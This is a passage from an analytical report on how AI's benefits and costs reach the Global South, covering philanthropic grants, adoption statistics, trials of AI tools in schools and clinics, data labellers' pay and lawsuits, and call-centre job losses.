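As the coordinating centre, GW also oversees the project's data infrastructure, which gives it considerable practical power over the data but not necessarily ownership. A hospital in Lusaka might have a contract that lets it refuse certain uses, or one of its scientists might sit on the committee that reviews requests. Outsiders could learn much more about local control from such arrangements than from the server's location.

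Control over specimens may matter even more, because researchers can copy a dataset for every partner but use up a blood sample when they test it. If PRISMA keeps the only samples in the United States, a Ghanaian scientist may have to compete with American laboratories for material from Ghanaian women. Storing duplicate samples in the countries of origin would help, as would giving local institutions a veto over exports and commercial use. Treaties cover some exchanges of biological material, but a study's terms still depend heavily on its contracts.

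There are good reasons to centralise some of this work. One repository can apply the same standards to every sample and may be cheaper than seven. An American centre may find it easier to recruit AI specialists. But the centre does not need to make all the decisions to have these advantages.

If a company uses PRISMA data to develop an accurate test for dangerous pregnancies, then sells it to Kenyan clinics at a price they can't afford, the women who provided the data will have helped other people more than themselves. An agreement on affordable prices would prevent this, and it would be much easier to negotiate before the data is available.

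### World: tokens for iris scans

Altman also co-founded World, formerly Worldcoin, a project separate from OpenAI that launched in 2023. Its operators scan a person's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and issue a digital credential to show that the person is a unique human. In many countries, they have also given some of the project's cryptocurrency directly to people.

Kenyans who signed up in 2023 could get 25 tokens, then worth about $50. Long queues formed in Nairobi, and the government suspended the project within about ten days of its launch. In May 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled that the operators had collected biometric data unlawfully. It found that they had not properly assessed the privacy risks and that offering tokens had undermined people's consent. The court ordered them to delete the Kenyans' data within seven days.

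Indonesia's communications ministry suspended World the same month, after finding that a local operator lacked the required registration. Some Indonesians had reportedly received up to 800,000 rupiah (about $48). Brazil's data protection authority had already barred World in January 2025 from paying for scans, reasoning that payment could distort the consent of people who needed the money.

World argues that the system protects privacy because the Orb deletes the images by default after converting them into a code. Banning payment also hurts people who would gladly accept $50 for a scan they regard as harmless. But few of them could have judged what the code might be worth to the company, or what would happen if the safeguards failed.

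PRISMA has a much stronger claim than World to serve its participants, since it studies their health and works with local researchers. But like World, it is an American-led project that collects information about the bodies of people in poorer countries. Kenya's experience with World suggests that local authorities can have real power over such projects, at least when they have a data protection law and a court willing to apply it.

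### How much of the money reaches the Global South?

It is possible to make a rough estimate for the OpenAI Foundation.

| Programme | Amount | Recipients' base | Where they spend it | Intended beneficiaries | Who keeps the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 and 2026 | $100 million | Almost all US | Almost all US | American communities | The nonprofits |
| Hepatitis C programme | $100 million | US | Four US states at first | American patients | Probably the coalition and its partners |
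| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | US for the named examples | Probably mostly US | Patients anywhere | Researchers anywhere, through open data |
| Farmer forecasts | $60 million | Mainly US; one in Mexico | Unknown split between US and programme countries | Farmers in Asia and East Africa | National agencies, if the handover works |
| PRISMA | $74.8 million | US-led consortium | Unknown split among seven countries | Mothers and children worldwide | GW runs the data infrastructure; control of samples unclear |
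| Cities Deliver, with Rockefeller | $50 million | Winners not yet announced | Cities worldwide | Up to 100 million residents | Depends on the projects |
| Horizon 1000, from OpenAI and Gates | $50 million, including technology | Not specified | Rwanda first | Patients of 1,000 African clinics | Not specified |

The total is about $460 million, excluding Cities Deliver, which has not announced any winners, and Horizon 1000, which is not a Foundation programme. The farming and PRISMA grants make up $135 million (29%) of that. If PRISMA is part of Public Data for Health, which also covers epidemiology, the total falls to about $385 million and their share rises to 35%.

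These percentages describe money for projects focused on the Global South, and some of it will pay for staff and buildings in the United States. If the projects spend between a quarter and three quarters of their grants in poorer countries, 7% to 26% of the traceable money will get there. About 15% seems a reasonable guess. Assuming the six farming groups receive equal amounts, only 2% or 3% would go directly to an organisation with headquarters in the Global South, where more than four fifths of the world's people live.

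The estimate could be badly wrong, because the traceable grants cover less than half of the $1 billion that the Foundation has approved. If none of the rest is for poorer countries, the share for projects focused on them falls from around 30% to about 13%. If the Foundation has approved large, unannounced projects in those countries, the share could be much higher. Cities Deliver might also raise the share a little.

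For comparison, the Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in areas such as health, education and small-scale farming (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*). The Gates Foundation has fewer assets than the OpenAI Foundation but decades more experience in poor countries. The OpenAI Foundation may direct more money there as it gains experience, and its farming programme is a promising start.

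### Does it matter where medical research happens?

OpenAI could fairly object that counting dollars by country undervalues medical research. American scientists developed the measles vaccine, which has saved tens of millions of lives, mostly in poorer countries. Mahajan and Trefethen point to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. It provided the data for AlphaFold2, an AI system that many drug researchers now use to predict the shapes of proteins. A grant to a laboratory in California could therefore do more for people in Malawi than a grant of the same size to a Malawian charity.

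This depends a good deal on what the laboratory studies. The Foundation's first science programme is on Alzheimer's disease, which affects people everywhere but is less urgent in countries where many children die of malaria. Taylor's priorities also include underfunded diseases that kill or disable many people, and work on those would make OpenAI's case much stronger. In March, the Foundation planned to begin that work with a workshop.

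The treatment also has to be cheap and simple enough to use, like the measles vaccine. UNC's personalised cancer vaccines require doctors to sequence each patient's tumour and design a product for that patient alone. AI may eventually make this affordable, but hospitals without reliable cancer diagnosis would be among the last to benefit. Patents and prices could delay access further, even if the original data was free.

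Finally, somebody has to get the treatment to patients. According to Makanju, a highly effective cure for hepatitis C has existed for over a decade, yet two thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. The Foundation is now spending $100 million to get them treated, starting in four states. If PRISMA leads to a new treatment for pregnant women, Zambia will face a similar problem with a much smaller health budget, and no one has yet promised to pay for delivering the treatment there.

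## Do people in poorer countries benefit by using the AI itself?

A Malawian nurse with a smartphone can already use ChatGPT for free, without a share of OpenAI's profits or a grant from its Foundation. If most people in poorer countries will soon be able to do the same, special plans to share AI's benefits may be redundant, as Dennis and colleagues put it. This is probably the best argument against such plans.

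Using AI takes far fewer resources than building it, and software is easier to export than tractors or power stations. By January 2025, people in most countries could use the leading chatbots, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Companies also have a selfish interest in spreading their products, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that developers may be charging below cost to win users, which amounts to a subsidy from investors. On this view, it matters little to a Rwandan clinic who governs the company that makes its software, as long as the software is cheap and works.

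### How many people use AI?

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 as users if they used any generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own systems, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. The newest figures, for April to June 2026, appear in a report by the Emirati newspaper البيان, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

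| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft concludes that the gap in AI use between rich and poorer countries is widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. In the latest quarter, the share of people using AI grew at about the same rate in both groups, roughly 5%. Poorer countries may be following the same path as rich countries, more than a year behind, or their use may level off sooner because so many people there are offline.

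Microsoft's averages imply that the Global South has about four fifths of the working-age people in the data and more than two thirds of the world's AI users. Microsoft's definition of the South must therefore include China, so its Southern average is a poor guide to AI use in Africa. iAfrica reports Microsoft's early 2026 figures for AI use as 23.1% in South Africa, 14.8% in Egypt and 10.1% in Nigeria.

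Even these numbers are unreliable. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of online Kenyan adults had used an AI tool in the past month with Microsoft's figure of 8.7%. The survey leaves out Kenyans who are offline, but that explains only part of the difference. Even if only a third of Kenyan adults were online, the survey would imply that about a third of all adults used AI, nearly four times Microsoft's figure. Online surveys tend to attract keen internet users. Microsoft has little data on what people do on Android phones and has to estimate it, which matters more in countries where few people own a computer.

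The Anthropic Economic Index measures use of a single product, Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. High-income countries averaged 2.02, about four times the average for middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*.

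AI use tends to rise with a country's income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tended to have 0.7% higher Claude use per person. If that relationship held across the whole range, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth as much use per person. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries well. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that countries like India or Kenya may not have to become rich before their people use AI more.

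There is little sign so far, though, that the gap in use between countries is narrowing. The index released in January 2026 drew on a million Claude conversations from one week in November 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* quotes its finding that there was "no evidence that low use countries are catching up", and also none that high-use countries were pulling away. In the next edition, Anthropic reported that the top 20 countries' share of per-person use had risen from 45% to 48%.

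Claude is popular with programmers and less well known than ChatGPT, so the index probably understates how widely AI has spread in poor countries. OpenAI's own study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is the best single piece of evidence for the redundancy argument, although fast growth is easier from a low base.

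Businesses show a similar gap. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The difference is larger for advanced uses. These figures leave out India's informal businesses, which employ most of its workers and probably use AI less.

### What does it cost?

In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240, which is 21% of $1,145, the upper income limit of the World Bank's low-income group. An American on an average income would spend the same share if the subscription cost about $1,400 a month.

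Most users avoid this cost by using free versions. Only about one in twenty ChatGPT users had a paid plan in 2025. From August of that year, free users could try GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, until they reached a message limit. A student who asks occasional questions loses little on the free version, but the limits matter more to a small firm that wants to use AI all day.

Paid plans have also become cheaper. At the start of 2025, no leading developer charged less in poorer countries. In August, OpenAI launched a plan called ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, or about $4.60. That is $55 a year, around 2% of average income in India and 5% of income for someone who earns $1,145 a year. OpenAI then offered Indians a free year, and Google gave 18 months of its paid Gemini plan to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator. By early 2026, OpenAI was selling Go in most of the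 world, at $8 a month in the United States.

The companies offered these discounts without being shamed into it, as the redundancy argument would predict. But the most generous offers went to India, which has more potential customers than any other poorer country. The offers were also temporary, and a company that gives its product away to win a market may raise the price once people depend on it.

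Software developers usually pay for AI by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Dennis and colleagues counted a million tokens of input and a million of output per month as moderate use. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cost $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

Chinese competition made such work much cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model, and charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same month's use would have cost $2.74, less than 3% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. The real saving was smaller, because R1 writes out long chains of reasoning and DeepSeek charges for them.

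DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it. A company or government can't withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded, which reduces the risk that a supplier will use access as political leverage. DeepSeek's free chatbot has done well where American firms have fewer paying customers. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

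Open weights are free to download, but running them costs money. The full version of R1 needs a server with several expensive chips, although smaller versions run on a laptop. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. Most Africans who use an open model therefore reach it through somebody else's servers, often abroad. Dennis and colleagues caution that further price cuts and good open models depend on competition, which may weaken if the cost of training keeps rising.

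### Electricity, connections and phones

People who can't charge a phone can't benefit from using AI, even if it is free. Microsoft estimates that 88.9% of people in the Global South have access to electricity, compared with 98.1% in the North. Nearly 600 million of the people without it live in Sub-Saharan Africa. Many others have electricity that fails for hours at a time, which is easier to manage with a battery-powered phone than with a clinic's computer.

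The next barrier is internet access. In the South, 65.7% of people use the internet, compared with 90.1% in the North. About 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline, according to the World Bank.

Based on Microsoft's figures, about 31% of internet users in the North used AI in early 2026, compared with 23% in the South. If the South's internet users had taken up AI at the North's rate, overall adoption there would have been roughly 20% instead of 15.4%, closing less than half of the 12-point gap with the North. Most of the remaining gap comes from people who have no internet connection, and a cheaper chatbot would not help them.

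Most people who are offline already live within range of a mobile broadband signal, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, so building more phone masts would solve only part of the problem. Many of them can't afford a phone that connects to the internet. The cheapest one costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries about half a month's income. Women are less likely than men to own one. Families often share a phone, and a free chatbot's daily message limit is more restrictive when several people share it.

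### Language and skills

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that AI adoption is lower in countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Such comparisons can't prove that language is the cause, since these countries may also have weaker schools or fewer office jobs.

Better language support seems to help where other barriers are low. Microsoft notes that adoption in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. Adoption reached 40.6% in South Korea in the second quarter of 2026 and rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Both countries are rich, but the share of people using AI also grew by 31% in Laos and 25% in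 Cambodia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, faster than the North's 20%.

Models have improved a good deal in the larger African and South Asian languages. MMMLU, a common test, consists of multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5 answered about 90% correctly in Hindi, 89% in Bengali, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. It got almost twice as many questions wrong in Yoruba as in Hindi.

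Swahili and Yoruba are the only two Sub-Saharan languages in the test, out of about 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. *AfroBench* (Ojo et al., 2025) covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, such as translation and answering questions. Models did much worse in most of these languages than in English. Open models also did worse than the best proprietary ones, so a Malawian developer who chose a free model to save money might have got worse Chichewa. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but translated exams are a poor test of whether an assistant can understand a mother describing a fever in dialect over a bad phone line.

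Spoken language matters most for people who can't read or type easily, and the goal of the language coalition that the Gates Foundation announced covers voice as well as text. Reaching all 3.4 billion people within five years would mean adding an average of 57 million a month. The coalition plans to build benchmarks to track its progress. If these measure only whether a model replies in a language such as Chichewa, the coalition could count people as able to use AI even if the replies are wrong or they have no phone.

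The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and African and Indian groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat that have worked on these languages for years. No Chinese developer has signed, even though Chinese open models are among the cheapest for local firms to adapt. The coalition's existence is some evidence that ordinary competition was not about to serve speakers of small languages, since these companies would then have had less need of a philanthropic campaign.

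People also need the skills to use the AI they get. According to Microsoft, 48.2% of people in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in the North. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. This may partly reflect who signed up first, but if experience does improve results, people who start late will get less from the same free product.

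### Are the users better off?

Adoption figures count people who open a chatbot, including those who get bad advice, so controlled trials are better evidence of whether AI helps.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports the most encouraging school trial, held in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. The researchers offered randomly selected secondary school students six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions and helped students with their prompts.

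Students who received the offer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to lift a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. On the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31. De Simone and colleagues equate this with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because students there learn so little in an ordinary year. Girls gained more than boys, and students who started with better marks gained more than those who started behind.

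The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't show whether Copilot or the extra supervised hours of English caused the gains. Six weeks is also too short to show whether the gains last.

A trial in Turkey suggests that the teachers and the prompts mattered. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm but didn't raise exam scores.

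This matters for poor countries because the free chatbots on the market are ordinary ones. Anthropic (2026) found that people in the poorest countries devote the highest share of their Claude use to coursework. If many of these students use it to get answers, heavy use could even leave them knowing less.

Small businesses in Kenya had more mixed results. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 entrepreneurs and randomly gave some an AI mentor on WhatsApp, powered by GPT-4, and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the mentor had made no difference to revenue or profit on average.

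The average combined two opposite effects. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their results by 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper. Those who had been doing badly ended up 8% to 10% worse off than similar people without the mentor. Both groups asked for advice, but struggling entrepreneurs tended to ask about harder problems. An experienced shopkeeper may also be better at spotting which suggestions would fail in her neighbourhood. The mentor ran on a 2023 model, so a current one might do less harm. The trial still shows that giving everyone the same tool can widen inequality within a poor country.

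OpenAI helped Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, run the best-known health study. The study tested an assistant, AI Consult, which checked clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake was. The clinician made the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the results from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

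Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. At that rate, the assistant would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year across all of Penda's clinics. But patients did not recover measurably better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Many visits were for minor illnesses that clear up anyway, so a real benefit for the few seriously ill patients would have been hard to detect.

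Penda was also an unusually good place to try the assistant. It already had electronic records, reliable connections and managers who worked hard to get staff to act on the warnings. At first, clinicians often left red signals unresolved, and they improved only after coaching. A rural health post in Malawi with paper records would need to put much more in place before it could use the assistant in the same way.

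More recent trials with doctors in Pakistan found both benefits and risks in using AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors 20 hours of training in using AI, then tested them on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using only conventional resources. In a second trial, the researchers planted errors in some of the AI's advice. Doctors who saw the flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw correct advice. Neither trial involved real patients, but together they suggest that a clinic without a specialist could benefit a lot from accurate AI advice but would have difficulty catching errors in it.

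Developers also report successes that nobody has tested in this way. Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report describes how a team from the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers in Burkina Faso into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The finding could save lives if the team learns the reason for this gap and can act on it. It also shows that people who never use a chatbot can benefit when their clinic uses one well, a benefit that adoption figures don't capture.

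### What would markets leave undone?

In the trials that went well, commercial developers supplied the model, and schools, clinics or researchers did the work needed to make it useful, such as training teachers, connecting software to patient records and persuading staff to heed warnings. Companies will pay for some of this work where they expect customers, but they have much less reason to do so for rural clinics or speakers of small languages. The Gates Foundation's $1 billion pledge is partly an attempt to fill that gap.

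The redundancy argument is therefore stronger for some people than for others. A graduate in Lagos who speaks English and owns a smartphone will probably get good, cheap AI whatever OpenAI's Foundation does, so buying her a subscription would waste money. But a profit-seeking AI company is unlikely to provide a health post in rural Malawi with solar panels, an internet connection and an assistant that understands spoken Chichewa.

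## Who in the Global South supplies AI, and who loses by it?

People in poorer countries also help to make AI, and some do jobs that it may replace. A Kenyan who labels images earns money from AI companies, while a call-centre agent in Manila may lose her job to their products. The Philippine government taxes her wages and her employer's profits, so it could lose tax revenue too. A benefit-sharing plan could help one of these three without helping the others.

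### Data labellers and content moderators

AI models learn partly from examples that people have sorted, described or corrected. Labellers outline pedestrians in photographs, rate a chatbot's answers, and mark violent text to train filters that block it. Developers usually buy this work from outsourcing firms or online platforms, which often hire people as freelancers or on short contracts. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi describes spending whole days zooming in on the wounds of dead people to outline them, without mental health support.

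OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, an American outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers got about $2, or 16% of the contract price, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. Part of the rest covered Sama's other costs, such as offices and supervisors.

Sama considers $2 a fair wage for the region. Its late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets". She had a point, since a labelling firm that paid several times a teacher's salary might draw teachers away from local schools. But that doesn't explain why the wage should be $2 rather than $3.

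There is little recent data on pay. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, most of them graduates. The women earned an average of about $170 in the previous month from their main platform or employer, and the men about $200. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but none of the women and only two in ten of the men earned enough to cover their living and working costs. The women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. The survey was voluntary and took place during mass layoffs, so the unhappiest workers may have been more likely to take part.

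Specialists earn much more. Rojas found platform work at $30 to $50 an hour for biologists and for programmers who speak Spanish. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. At that rate, a Kenyan who worked 160 hours a month would earn $2,560, more than twelve times what the men in the survey earned. The number of Kenyans, if any, who are paid at least that rate is unknown.

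Some labellers have preferred this work to the alternatives. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* describes a Kenyan who left a job at CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm, because he could earn $10 to $20 an hour at home through a platform called Remotasks. As more people joined, the pay per project fell. In March 2024, Kenyan labellers suddenly lost access to Remotasks. They say the platform still owed them money. Its parent company says it paid for all completed tasks and closed accounts that had broken its rules.

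Labellers in the Philippines had similar complaints. For *Behind the AI boom* (2023), the *Washington Post* journalists Tan and Cabato interviewed 36 people who had worked for Remotasks there, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments.

### The Kenyan court cases

Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama, which was then moderating Facebook posts for Meta. In 2022 he sued both companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, he claims that the job advertisements were misleading, that the graphic content left him with post-traumatic stress disorder, and that Sama fired him for trying to form a union. Sama denies the allegations and says it fired him for bullying colleagues.

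Meta's main defence is that it never employed Motaung. His lawyers reply that Sama acted as Meta's agent, since Sama's moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time. If developers are responsible only for their direct employees, they can buy labour through contractors and leave the contractors with the liability.

Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost in 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024. The appeal ruling allowed a case by 185 dismissed moderators, who are seeking $1.6 billion, to proceed, according to DW. In a newer case, 30 former moderators want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In February 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued, the court postponed another ruling, and his case had still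 not reached trial.

Meta ended a major contract with Sama in 2026, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Even a complete victory in court would not oblige Meta to contract for work in Kenya again.

This puts the Kenyan government in an awkward position, because it wants outsourcing jobs. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that after moderators sued Sama, the company took its problem to the president. It also identifies at least 12 publicly documented arrangements between Kenya and technology companies since 2023, many with undisclosed terms. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. A benefit-sharing plan that deals only with governments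 could therefore leave out the workers who supply the AI industry.

Another Kenyan ruling may help more of these workers than a large award of damages would. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that the ruling gives outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements.

### Languages and minerals

People also supply AI with training data by writing and speaking. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, mostly without paying the people who wrote it. A Kenyan journalist's articles may have helped train a chatbot to write Swahili, but she has no practical way to find out or to ask for payment.

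Speech is easier to pay for, because somebody usually has to record it. In India, the organisation Karya has paid people about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the minimum wage, to read sentences aloud in their own languages. They receive further payments when Karya resells the data, as the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Rewards* (2023). Karya is small, but it shows that buyers will pay much more than the lowest wage workers would accept.

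Mining is further removed from AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces about three quarters of the world's cobalt, used in many rechargeable batteries, and roughly two fifths of its tantalum, used in small components on circuit boards. AI companies account for only part of this demand, since phones and electric cars use the same metals. Some Congolese miners dig by hand in tunnels that can collapse. In 2024, rebels seized the mining area of Rubaya, which yields around 15% of the world's tantalum. United Nations experts estimated that the rebels were collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade.

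Civil society groups from developing countries said in a joint statement that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water "without the voice and power to shape and benefit" from AI (Lean 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). But some of these suppliers have much more bargaining power than others. In 2025, Congo suspended cobalt exports and then imposed quotas, which pushed up the world price. Kenyan labellers have no similar leverage, because a platform can find replacements in other countries within days. Even in Congo, the government holds the leverage, and a higher price helps miners only if some of the money reaches them.

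### Call centres

For many graduates in Manila or Bangalore, a call centre job was the way into formal office work, but that route is narrowing. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and 2024.

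Yet the Philippine contact-centre industry is still hiring. Its association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, over 60,000 more than in 2024 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*).

Both figures can be true, because one covers the world and the other covers a single country that competes on price. If there were 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3% fall would remove 530,000 jobs, and the Philippines could still add 60,000 if other countries lost 590,000. Revelio Labs finds that the decline began in high-income countries, so some of the work may have moved to the Philippines even as AI reduced the total. The figures also cover different periods and kinds of work, since the Philippine count includes back-office services.

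It is harder to establish how much of the global decline is due to AI. Revelio Labs compared call-centre jobs with other office jobs in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT launched, after which call-centre jobs stalled or shrank while the others kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have hurt both, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes, such as customers switching from phone calls to apps.

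The Philippine figures may also make the situation look better than it is, because a headcount could still include workers on "floating status". Employers can use this status to suspend people's work for up to six months without formally dismissing them. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people.

The national outsourcing association now expects the wider industry to employ between 1.85 and 2.14 million people in 2028, compared with 1.9 million in 2025. Its earlier target was 2.5 million. Quiambao's *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (2026) gives a 2028 revenue forecast of $43.3 to $50.5 billion, up from about $40 billion. At the low end of both forecasts, revenue would grow by about 8% while employment fell by about 3%.

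The economist JC Punongbayan is less worried. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), Punongbayan thinks the target was lowered partly because the earlier one was too ambitious, and points out that American proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring. AI may even help Filipino workers attract new clients by making them more productive. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better language tools make it easier to "trade labor" across borders.

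People who do leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### When an AI subscription replaces a contract

An invented example shows where the money goes. An American retailer pays a Philippine contractor $2 million a year to answer a million calls, or $2 each, then switches to an AI service that charges 40 cents a call. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a range of $2 to $10 a call for human agents, so $2 is at the bottom. The post predicts that AI calls will cost pennies, so 40 cents is a cautious figure.

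| Per year | Philippine contract | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer pays | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Wages in the Philippines | $900,000 | $0 |
| Philippine landlords and other suppliers | $600,000 | $0 |
| Foreign software and equipment | $200,000 | $0 |
| Contractor's profit before tax | $300,000 | $0 |
| AI company's costs | $0 | $250,000 |
| AI company's profit before tax | $0 | $150,000 |
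| Retailer's extra profit before tax | $0 | $1,600,000 |
| Philippine tax (25% of profit, 10% of wages) | $165,000 | $0 |
| US federal tax (21% of the profits shown) | $0 | $367,500 |

The Philippines loses $1.8 million in wages, profits and payments to suppliers. The retailer gains the most, more than ten times the AI company's profit. If competition forces the retailer to cut its prices, American shoppers get most of that gain instead. So even if the AI company promised to share all its profit, the money would cover only a small part of what the Philippines had lost.

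The loss could be smaller than the table shows. If all the workers found new jobs at 80% of their old pay, they would lose $180,000 in wages instead of $900,000. The Philippines also gives many outsourcing firms tax breaks, so it may have been collecting less than $165,000. In the United States, an AI company that is still losing money would pay little or no tax.

If the customer is a Philippine bank, the bank saves money, but its payments go abroad to the AI company. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office, and a company can sell software without one. The Philippines has charged 12% value added tax on foreign digital services since 2025. This recovers some revenue, but it is a tax on the purchase, and the bank may bear it. Governments are negotiating a United Nations tax convention that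 would address cross-border services, but the United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

Cheaper calls could also bring gains. At 40 cents a call, a small hotel in Cebu could afford to answer its phone all night, which it could not do at $2. A Filipino entrepreneur could sell that service to thousands of hotels and keep the profit and the tax in the country, minus what she paid for the underlying model.

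### Will poorer countries catch up or fall behind?

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe the general version of this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many developing countries depend on exports of raw materials or of goods and services produced with cheap labour. If AI lets rich countries use less of either, the prices of those exports fall, and a poor country has to export more to pay for the same imports. The country as a whole can then become poorer even as the world becomes richer.

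Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI tends to produce dominant firms, because software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. The countries where those firms are based can tax them and compensate their own displaced workers. But the Philippines can't tax a company in California to compensate workers in Manila, so compensation across borders requires an international agreement or a gift.

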